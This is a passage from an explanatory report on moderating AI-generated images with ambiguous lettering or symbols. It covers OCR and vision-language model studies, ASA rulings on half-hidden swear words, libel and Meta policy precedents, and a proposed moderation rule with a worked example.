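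Instructions may not prevent this. Gardella and colleagues told their models to preserve the spelling and not to invent missing text, but some still corrected spelling mistakes inconsistently. The best model in the comparison corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but not "permamentes". Another model, Surya, often produced an English word when the marks on a Spanish page were unclear. A checker that did the same would probably transcribe Nike's flame-like logo as "Air" and not mention the Arabic word that some people saw.

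The problem also occurs in other languages. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, altered the letters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and gave it to five vision-language models and two conventional OCR programs. In Greek, the median rise in character errors was 13 to 42 percentage points for the models and 3 to 6 for the OCR programs. In Arabic, it was 11 to 26 points for the models and again 3 to 6 for the programs. The models may have been replacing odd words with familiar ones, but the researchers note that the models may just be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences. Some methods for reducing errors in Greek made the same models worse in Arabic, so a company has to test each script separately.

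When letters are hidden instead of changed, a model may invent the missing text. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) tested this with degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. A small model trained to answer only from marks it could read reliably scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on accuracy without invented text, which suggests that training can reduce such inventions.

Models can also fail to read text that people find easy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, printed the two halves of eight-letter words over each other in red and green. The human readers identified all the words, while the best model, GPT-5, identified about 20%. With Chinese idioms made of spliced characters, no model got more than about 5% exactly right. The study had only ten human readers, but the gap is too wide for the small sample to explain. The models tested date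 from 2025 or earlier. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) and *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) both report that people can read hidden messages in some images where vision-language models and moderation software miss them.

In most of these studies the ideal is an exact transcript, which suits an archive, but a company judging an ambiguous sign needs to know what people will read, and people correct words too. If an OCR program leaves out the smeared R and reports the swear word, its output matches what only 20% of viewers read. A model that restores SHIRTS matches the reading of 70%, but misses the one that will cause complaints. The company should therefore run both kinds of software and treat any difference between their answers as a warning.

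### Faces, ducks and rabbits

OCR only reads text, so the only automatic way to judge a red patch or a shape that may be a face is to use a model that interprets pictures. Research on how such models handle ambiguity has mostly used illusory faces and images with two interpretations.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on 29 images that people can see in two ways, such as the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. Most models strongly preferred one interpretation. Changing the image's brightness or colour rarely altered the preference, while rewording the question or the labels had more effect. The models' preferences matched people's first impressions only to a limited extent, though those impressions came from just three people. The models are now old, but the result shows why asking one model the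 same question 100 times can't replace asking 100 people, since the model's answers may all reflect the same fixed preference.

Newer research adds the equivalent of blank controls. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used photographs of objects in which people see faces, such as a power socket. They asked six models to classify each face as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They showed the models the face-like part of the photograph, the same part cut into tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of its average colour. The table shows how often four of the models classified 400 faces as human when people had judged them non-human.

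| Model | Face-like part | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Without the controls, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL would look much alike. The controls show that LLaVA-1.5's answer depends at least partly on the arrangement of the face, while Qwen2-VL gives the same answer even more readily when there is nothing to see. When asked simply to describe 20 of the plain patches, Qwen2-VL described a person in every one.

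The wording of the prompt affected the answers as much as it can with people. LLaVA-1.5 labeled 11% of the face-like parts human when the prompt gave only the category names, and 59% when the prompt described each category as a kind of face. Adding that the picture might contain a face-like pattern raised the figure to 96%, but the model then also labeled every plain patch human. A prompt such as "Check this image for hidden slurs" could have a similar effect, although this study did not test words. All six models are small or several years old, so a company would need to repeat the test on the model it uses.

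Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) use "pareidolia" in a different sense in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. They found that some networks that convert images into numerical features produce smooth, regular patterns even from pure noise. These patterns make it harder to pick out objects using the features, but they don't mean the networks would report a face or a word.

### Checking the software against people

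Software may still help to find ambiguous images. Ding, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing*, trained models to give a probability for every possible word instead of a single answer, then hid the top or bottom half of printed words. With one half of "hear" hidden, a model divided its probability between "hear" and "heal". The researchers also timed 54 English and 57 Chinese speakers as they read half-hidden text. The top halves of words gave the models more information than the bottom halves, especially in English, and the reading times showed the same pattern. A model's uncertainty may therefore help to predict which words people will struggle with. To find out whether a model also predicts the wrong words people will see, a company would have to compare the model's answers with people's.

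1. Draw a sample of images from the generator in use. Include images that the software flagged, images that it passed and images in which it found no text, and choose at random within each group. Add blank controls and clear signs.

2. Collect a spread of readings from the software. Use at least two conventional OCR programs and two vision-language models from different developers, with both the full picture and a close-up. Ask the models a neutral question, don't show them the prompt, and record every answer, including "no text". *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) offers a partial precedent. It repeated its measurements with a second OCR program, got consistent results, and labelled 400 samples by hand to check a model's readability scores. Most of the characters in that study were clear, however, and two programs that agree on clear text may both miss the same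 smear.

3. Get readings from people for the same images, using the unprompted test and the panels described earlier. The people shouldn't see the software's answers.

4. Compare the two spreads. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and software shares for each reading. Suppose 90% of the software's runs on the SHIRTS sign say SHIRTS, none report the swear word and 10% find no word. Compared with the human split of 70%, 20% and 10%, the result is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. But software that reported SHIRTS in 50% of runs and the swear word in 40% would also score 0.20, although it exaggerates the problem instead of missing it. The company should therefore record separately how far the software overestimates or underestimates each offensive reading.

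5. Set the range in which people must look. Group the images by how many software runs reported a banned word, and count how many in each group would fail the company's verdict rule on the human answers. The table gives invented results for images with damaged lettering and 20 runs per image.

| Runs that report a banned word | Images shown to people | Images that fail | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
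| 0 | 200 | 4 (2%) | Software passes them, with spot checks |
| 1 to 15 | 100 | 45 (45%) | People |
| 16 to 20 | 100 | 97 (97%) | Software rejects them |

The 2% in the top row matters because that group is usually by far the largest. If a service makes 10,000 images with damaged lettering in a day and they fall into the three groups as 9,000, 800 and 200, the software will pass about 180 images in the largest group that should fail. That is a quarter of the day's total of 734. Because the 2% comes from only four images, the true number could be from about 50 to 450. The company could reduce it by also sending people the images where the programs read the lettering differently, or where one finds text and another doesn't, even if no program reports a banned word.

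Rejecting 3% of the bottom group wrongly is acceptable for new images, but a person should confirm every removal of finished work.

6. Repeat the comparison whenever the generator or the checker changes. In ToxicBench, the same pipeline flagged 50% of one generator's images and 91% of another's. Safety training can also distort offensive words enough to defeat the OCR while some people can still read them, so a fall in the number of flags doesn't prove that the generator has improved. Updating the checker can matter just as much. In Lee and colleagues' tests on English pages, look-alike letters raised the word error rate by 1.65 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by only 0.23 for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that moved from one to the other and kept its old range would be relying on human readings it had compared with a different model.

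## Writing the moderation rule and handling complaints

Some images that upset people will get past any mix of software and reviewers, so a company needs a written rule for handling complaints. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is a useful model because it has ruled for years on swear words that advertisers cut short, partly covered or hinted at with a similar word. Advertisers usually did this as a joke, while a generator does it by accident, but in both cases somebody has to judge how viewers will read the result.

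### Rulings on half-hidden swear words

The ASA (2012) assessed a sofa shop's slogan under a code that bans anything "likely to cause serious or widespread offence". Whether something meets that description depends on the context, medium, audience, product and prevailing standards. The table lists this case and five later ones.

| Advertiser | What people saw or heard | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The Sofa King, 2012 | "Where the Prices are Sofa King Low!" in a local newspaper | Banned |
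| Booking.com, 2015 | "Booking" wherever a swear word would fit, on TV and in cinemas | Allowed |
| BrewDog, 2020 | The F-word and "You CO2", with a beer can over the word's middle letters | Banned on posters and in a free newspaper, allowed in two magazines |
| Domino's, 2021 | "STFU!", a rude abbreviation for "be quiet", on a leaflet | Allowed |
| Tesco Mobile, 2022 | "What a load of shiitake", "They're taking the pistachio" and "For fettuccine's sake" | Banned, except for the printed fettuccine ad |
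| KFC, 2023 | "FINALLY F CKIN' GOOD", with chips over the gap | Banned only where the ad didn't also spell out "finger lickin'" |

In these cases the ASA considered whether viewers would recognise the swear word, how offensive it was and who would see it. An earlier BrewDog poster had stopped at "MOTHERFU", but the ASA still treated it as a clear reference to the full word. For Tesco, the ASA compared both sound and spelling. "Shiitake" and "pistachio" each begin with something close to a swear word, but "fettuccine" neither looks nor sounds like the F-word. On a digital poster, however, pictures of pasta covered the middle of the phrase, so passers-by read "For F" and "sake" before the full word appeared. The ASA banned that version because of the letters people could see.

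Surrounding text could also make an ambiguous word acceptable. KFC used the same picture of chips covering letters in an email and two posters. The email and one poster included the words "finger lickin'", from the company's slogan, and the ASA cleared both. The other poster left those words out. KFC produced research showing that 90% of consumers associated the slogan with the company, but the ASA thought many people still wouldn't know it. The ASA had good reason not to treat the 90% as decisive, because someone who recognises the slogan may still not read it behind a pile of chips. But it had no better figure, and none of the six rulings cites a test in which people looked at the ad and said what they read.

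Without such a test, it is unclear what share of viewers must recognise the word. The ASA thought BrewDog's hidden word would be clear to "most of those who saw it". In the KFC case, it was enough that "many" people would not realise the covered word was harmless. In the Domino's case, the ASA accepted that some people would know what STFU stood for, but cleared the leaflet because it contained no explicit language. That is hard to reconcile with its ruling against the Tesco poster, where the only visible part of the swear word was an F. GALA's *What the actual fudge*, a lawyer's post on an advertising lawyers' blog, calls the earlier BrewDog ruling understandable but says the Tesco decision "strains credulity".

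The Booking.com case shows the difference between reading a swear word and being reminded of one. The ASA agreed that many viewers would get the joke, but the actor pronounced "booking" clearly enough that people wouldn't generally mistake it for the F-word. The cinema advertising trade body had argued that the code shouldn't protect people from offence caused by "their own worldliness". This is partly right, because a viewer who finds a swear word in a smear has supplied part of it. But the same argument would clear BrewDog's beer can, where viewers also have to supply the letters. The Booking.com comparison fits viewers of the SHIRTS sign who read SHIRTS and notice how close it is to a swear word, but not those who read the swear word itself.

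Advertisers get less leeway with more offensive words. The ASA believes they should generally not use or even allude to the F-word, or to the words behind Tesco's mushroom and pistachio puns. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the code, advises that "fudging" and "flipping" are unlikely to cause serious or widespread offence. It also advises that no context will make language acceptable if it offends on grounds such as race, disability or sex.

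The same content can be acceptable for one audience and not for another. BrewDog's ad was unacceptable in Metro, a free newspaper, although Metro said 98% of its readers were over 18. It was acceptable in The Week and The Economist, which readers have to buy and which print similar language. Whether children are likely to see an ad also matters. CAP describes a bed retailer's TV ad that joked about whether you could "ship the bed". The ASA thought the pun might not seriously offend adults, but that young viewers might not notice the difference between "ship" and the swear word, so the ad needed scheduling restrictions.

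The number of complaints did not decide these rulings. The ASA upheld three people's complaints about Sofa King but rejected 2,345 about Booking.com. In its annual report for 2012, it explained that a single complaint can lead to an ad's withdrawal. Expert advice wasn't a reliable guide either. An outdoor advertising company had shown a design very similar to KFC's to CAP's advisers, who thought it was likely to be acceptable.

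### What changed in the Sofa King ruling

The ASA first ruled against The Sofa King on 29 February 2012. According to HuffPost's *'Sofa King Low' Slogan Banned As Offensive By Advertising Standards Agency*, the ASA found that people could interpret the slogan as a derivative of the F-word. It also said consumer research had shown that word to be so offensive that ads shouldn't use it at all, even when it was relevant to a product's name.

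The ASA replaced that text with a revised ruling in June. It now said that the phrase sounded like a derivative of the swear word "when spoken and heard", and dropped the reference to research. According to a notice on the ruling, the wording has changed but the decision to ban the ad hasn't. The notice gives no reason for the change.

Melon Farmers (2012), an anti-censorship website, printed the two versions together and reported that the shop's owner, Mark Kypta, said he had appealed. Kypta had pointed out that the ASA rejected 52 complaints about Burger King ads with phrases such as "king tasty". The website inferred that the appeal led to the new wording, which is plausible because ten of the 14 non-broadcast cases that the ASA's Independent Reviewer sent back in 2012 ended with new wording. But the reviewer's report for that year doesn't mention Sofa King.

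The revised ruling is based on how the phrase sounds instead of how people interpret it, although the ad was in a newspaper, where readers would hear the phrase only if they read it aloud or in their heads. CAP's advice still cites the February date and describes the slogan as likely to be "misread", so advertisers get two different answers about whether sound or appearance matters. A company that revises a decision about an image can avoid this confusion by publishing its reasons and correcting any guidance based on the old version.

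### How courts choose a reader

English libel courts have to settle what a statement means before they can decide whether it is true. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a Facebook comment in which Nicola Stocker wrote that her former husband had "tried to strangle" her. The trial judge found two meanings of "strangle" in a dictionary: to kill by squeezing the throat, and to constrict the throat painfully. He reasoned that the husband had succeeded in doing the second, so "tried" must refer to killing. The Supreme Court rejected this approach because people skim Facebook comments, much as they follow a conversation, and an ordinary reader would have understood that he had grasped her by the throat. Police had seen red marks on her neck, so the comment was substantially true in that sense.

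Neither the writer's intention nor a survey of readers affects the meaning in a libel case. The judge imagines an ordinary, reasonable person who can read between the lines but isn't looking for scandal. Moderators could usefully copy the Supreme Court's attention to how people really use a medium. Someone who zooms in on a sign and studies each stroke makes much the same mistake as the judge with the dictionary. But a libel court also has to choose a single meaning. For the SHIRTS sign that would presumably be SHIRTS, which 70% of viewers read, and the court would disregard the 20% who read the swear word.

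A Nevada court took a different approach to intent in 1990. Two families claimed that the band Judas Priest had hidden the words "do it" in a song, and that this had led two young men to shoot themselves. Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead accepted that people could hear the words once someone had located and amplified the passage, but he found that they were a chance combination of the singer's breathing and a guitar sound. The families lost because they had not proved that anyone put the words there deliberately or that the words caused the shootings.

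The Judas Priest judgment is a poor model for a moderation rule because it depended on intent. Judge Whitehead was deciding whether a band should pay damages, whereas a company can redraw a sign without blaming anyone. The generator produces every smeared slur by accident, so a company that followed the judgment would never act on one, even though accidental slurs can upset viewers.

### What company policies cover

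Meta has the most detailed published system for symbols with several meanings, and much of what the public knows about it comes from the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025). According to the Board, Meta sorts symbols associated with hateful groups and ideologies into three lists. The table shows what happens when someone posts a symbol without a caption or other context. A strike is a mark against the user's account.

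| Kind of symbol | Size of list | What Meta does without context |
|---|---|---|
| Notorious, and in heavy use by banned groups | Very short | Removes it, with a strike if it is the main focus of the image |
| Mostly used in connection with a banned group or ideology | Much longer | Removes it without a strike |
| Associated with a banned group but also common in harmless settings | Very short | Removes it without a strike |

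The harmless uses in the last row count only if the user supplies some context. This requirement suits generated pictures poorly, because a picture may contain a symbol that the user never noticed and so never explained.

The Board considered three Instagram posts. One showed a kolovrat, a type of swastika that both neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use, with the words "Slavic Army". Another combined an Odal rune, an old European letter that the Nazis adopted, with a swastika necklace, a rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". The Board agreed with Meta that both should be removed. It also agreed that the third post, which showed drawings of the same rune around a sword, could stay up, because the caption gave a neutral history of the rune and a sword alone was not enough to show support for a hateful ideology. A minority would have kept the kolovrat post, arguing that Slavic pride does not automatically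 mean white nationalism.

This is a sensible way to judge what a clear symbol means, because it relies on several signs that support the same interpretation. But nobody disputed that the marks were a kolovrat and a rune. The decision doesn't explain how to judge a scratch on a wall that only some people see as a rune, and the caption can't establish what the scratch looks like.

The Board also worried that Meta removes too many harmless posts. Meta had never fully audited its two short lists, and its internal definition of a "reference" to a banned group was broader than the one it published. In *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (August 2025), Meta promised to describe its approach to references more clearly. It agreed only to assess the feasibility of the Board's other three recommendations, which included regular audits and a public explanation of the lists. In November 2026,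 Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* still had the narrower definition. It also stated that if a user's intention is unclear, "we default to removing content".

Meta's response also describes banks of images it has already judged, which its software uses to find copies. A company that wrongly banked the SHIRTS sign could therefore remove every copy of the picture. To catch such mistakes, Meta has a system that looks for banked images that keep matching harmless posts.

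Meta's *Community Standards* apply to all content, including AI-generated content. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", and a stricter rule for advertisers bans slurs in any context. The definition is written as if everyone can tell which word is on the screen.

The companies that make generators aim their rules mainly at users. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban threats, harassment and hate-based violence. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates hate speech, though Google may make exceptions for purposes such as education and art. Adobe's guidelines for its generative tools prohibit users from trying to create hateful or highly offensive content that attacks or dehumanises a group. None of these policies has a test for lettering that people read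 in different ways. A user who asks for a street of shops and gets a picture containing a swear word has broken none of them, and none covers what the company should do with the picture. All three companies revise their policies often, so anyone drafting a rule should check the current text.

### Whose intention, if anyone's

A generator has no intentions to judge, so a moderation rule can instead depend on what the user requested, what reading the company could have foreseen, or the user's decision to publish.

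A moderation rule based on the prompt would miss offensive words that the generator produces by accident. The Firefly complainant had asked for no lettering, so such a rule would not have applied. Viewers never see the prompt, and an accidental swear word looks the same to them as a requested one. The rule could also punish a user whose request for a slur produced only an unreadable scribble. However, the company already has a record of the prompt and can use it to distinguish someone who tried to produce a slur from someone who wanted a collage for an article.

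A rule based on foreseeable readings is closer to what the ASA considers, and it protects viewers whatever caused the lettering. Evaluators can also test it. But almost any reading seems foreseeable once someone has complained about it, so a person who hasn't seen the complaint should list the likely readings. People can also find words in plain linen, and a company can't be responsible for every one of them, so evaluators should compare viewers' reports with their reports on blank controls. "Foreseeable" has to mean foreseeable by a person with the right knowledge, such as the distributor who spotted "Allah" in Nike's logo.

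Posting a picture is a human choice. The user has had a chance to look at the picture, and the caption may show what they wanted people to see. However, readers tend to settle on one word and miss the others, and nobody can spot an insult in a script they can't read. A rule based on publication would also not protect a user who is the first person to see a slur. The choice to publish means much more if the company has already warned the user about the offensive reading.

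The best arrangement is to judge the image by its foreseeable readings and the user by the prompt and their later choices. Meta's system already partly separates the two, because it removes some symbols without giving the user a strike. Some people will feel that a deliberate insult deserves harsher treatment than an accident. A platform can apply a harsher penalty to the user's account while judging the image the same way in both cases, since the letters look the same.

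### A model rule

A company could adopt the following text and change the numbers to suit its service:

1. **Viewers.** The company judges an image by what its likely viewers read in it, at normal size and in its full setting, before anyone suggests a reading. If the suspected word targets a group or belongs to another language, the company also asks members of that group or readers of that language, and counts their answers separately.
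2. **Threshold.** The company acts if viewers report a banned word clearly more often than they do on blank controls, and the share who find the image harmful exceeds the limit for that kind of word. Exceeding the limit in either set of viewers is enough.
3. **First decision.** A trained reviewer lists the possible readings before opening the complaint. The reviewer can have a new image redrawn on reasonable suspicion, but needs viewers' answers to remove a published one.
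4. **Evidence.** A complainant supplies the image or a link, says where they saw it, and states what they read and whether anyone had told them to look for it. They don't have to prove that other people read the same thing.
5. **Appeal.** The complainant or the user can appeal within 21 days. Someone who took no part in the first decision commissions a new viewer test, makes a binding decision and publishes the reasons.
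6. **Meanwhile.** A new image waits until the company has decided. A published image stays up, unless the suspected word is a severe slur, in which case the company hides the image behind a notice. Nobody adds it to a bank for automatic matching before the appeal is over.
7. **Penalties.** The company penalises a user only for requesting a banned word, or for republishing an image after learning that it failed the test.

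The wording about viewers follows the Supreme Court in considering the medium, but it relies on a count of real people instead of one imagined viewer. The count uses answers people gave before reading the complaint, because otherwise a campaign could get almost any smudge removed by telling people what to see in it. If a complaint goes viral, this count will understate how many people see the insult, so the company should also publish the result from a group that has read the complaint.

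The limits in the next table use the formula from the discussion of verdicts, with a weight of 1 for a needless redraw, 9 for a needless removal or the wrongful release of a swear word, and 49 for the wrongful release of a severe slur. These weights are illustrative, and a company would have to defend its own.

| Decision | Limit for a swear word | Limit for a severe slur |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw a new image | 10% | 2% |
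| Remove a published image | 50% | 16% |

Counting the targeted group separately can decide a case. Only 4.5% of the public objected to the scribbled slur in the earlier example, which is below the limit for removal, but 57% of the people it targets objected, so a published copy would be removed under this rule.

The reviewer should list the possible readings using the method described earlier, because looking isn't enough. If 20% of people read the swear word on the SHIRTS sign, a single reviewer has an 80% chance of missing it, and five reviewers working separately would all miss it about a third of the time.

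Complainants only have to answer easy questions, because the company can run a viewer test and they can't. The company uses their answers to set up the test. Having seen a close-up or been given a hint beforehand is not a reason to reject someone's complaint. A hundred complaints about one image are a reason to test it sooner, but they don't prove that most viewers read it the way the complainants did.

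The appeal deadline comes from the ASA. According to the ASA's *Independent reviews*, a party has 21 days to ask for a review and must either offer new evidence that it couldn't reasonably have supplied earlier or allege a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process. The reviewer is independent of the ASA's Council, but the Council makes the final decision on its own ruling. According to the ASA's *2025 independent reviewer report*, the reviewer asks whether the substance of a ruling was "irrational or indefensible".

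That test is too weak for a disputed reading. A reviewer's guess that few people will see a swear word may be rational but wrong, and new viewers can show that it is wrong. The Oversight Board is a better precedent for the power to decide, because its decisions on individual posts bind Meta while its policy recommendations do not. Under the model rule, the person who hears an appeal could likewise overturn the verdict on an image and recommend, but not impose, changes to the list of banned words. To keep costs down, the company could charge for repeated appeals that bring nothing new, but the first appeal should be free.

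The ASA also has a procedure for holding back a ruling during a review, and *Updates to complaint handling procedures* sets a deadline for requests. In the model rule, whether the image stays visible during the appeal depends on how much damage a delay could do. Hiding a harmless picture for a week is a nuisance for its maker, but a severe slur left up that long could hurt many people, even if the company finally removes it.

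### Applying the rule to the SHIRTS sign

Suppose a user has just generated the street of shops for a leaflet. One OCR program reads SHIRTS and another reads the swear word, so the company's software sends the picture to a reviewer. The reviewer lists SHIRTS, SHIFTS, the swear word and "no word" as possible readings, and has the sign redrawn. The reviewer doesn't need to test the sign on viewers, because redrawing the R takes seconds. The sign's 12% is only just above the 10% limit, and measuring a share that small to within two percentage points would take about 1,000 people.

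Suppose the software missed the problem and the user published the picture on a neighbourhood website. A month later somebody complains and attaches a close-up of the sign. The reviewer lists the readings before opening the complaint, then arranges a quick test of the whole picture instead of the close-up. Out of 50 viewers, ten read it and six (12%) object. The picture stays up because the limit for removing published work is 50%. The company tells the user about the reading and offers a free redraw.

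The complainant appeals. A different staff member recruits 100 new viewers, and 20 of them read the swear word in the image, while one reads it in the blank controls. Twelve of the 100 object to the image. Allowing for chance, the share of all likely viewers who object is probably between 7% and 20%, so the appeal fails. The published reasons should include all these numbers, because the complainant is entitled to know that one viewer in five saw the same word.

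If the prompt asked for the swear word disguised as SHIRTS, the picture still stays up, but the company can penalise the user. If the shop sells children's clothes, the company may decide that wrongly leaving the sign up is as bad as releasing a severe slur. The limit then falls to 16%, and the company would remove the sign because 18% of viewers objected to that version earlier.

A user who puts the picture on a billboard in Britain also has to satisfy the ASA, which has no 50% limit. The swear word on the sign is a form of the one Tesco's mushroom alluded to, and the ASA might well decide that one viewer in five counts as "many". If the user can't redraw the sign, the KFC rulings suggest that printing "shirts" clearly elsewhere on the poster would be a simple precaution.
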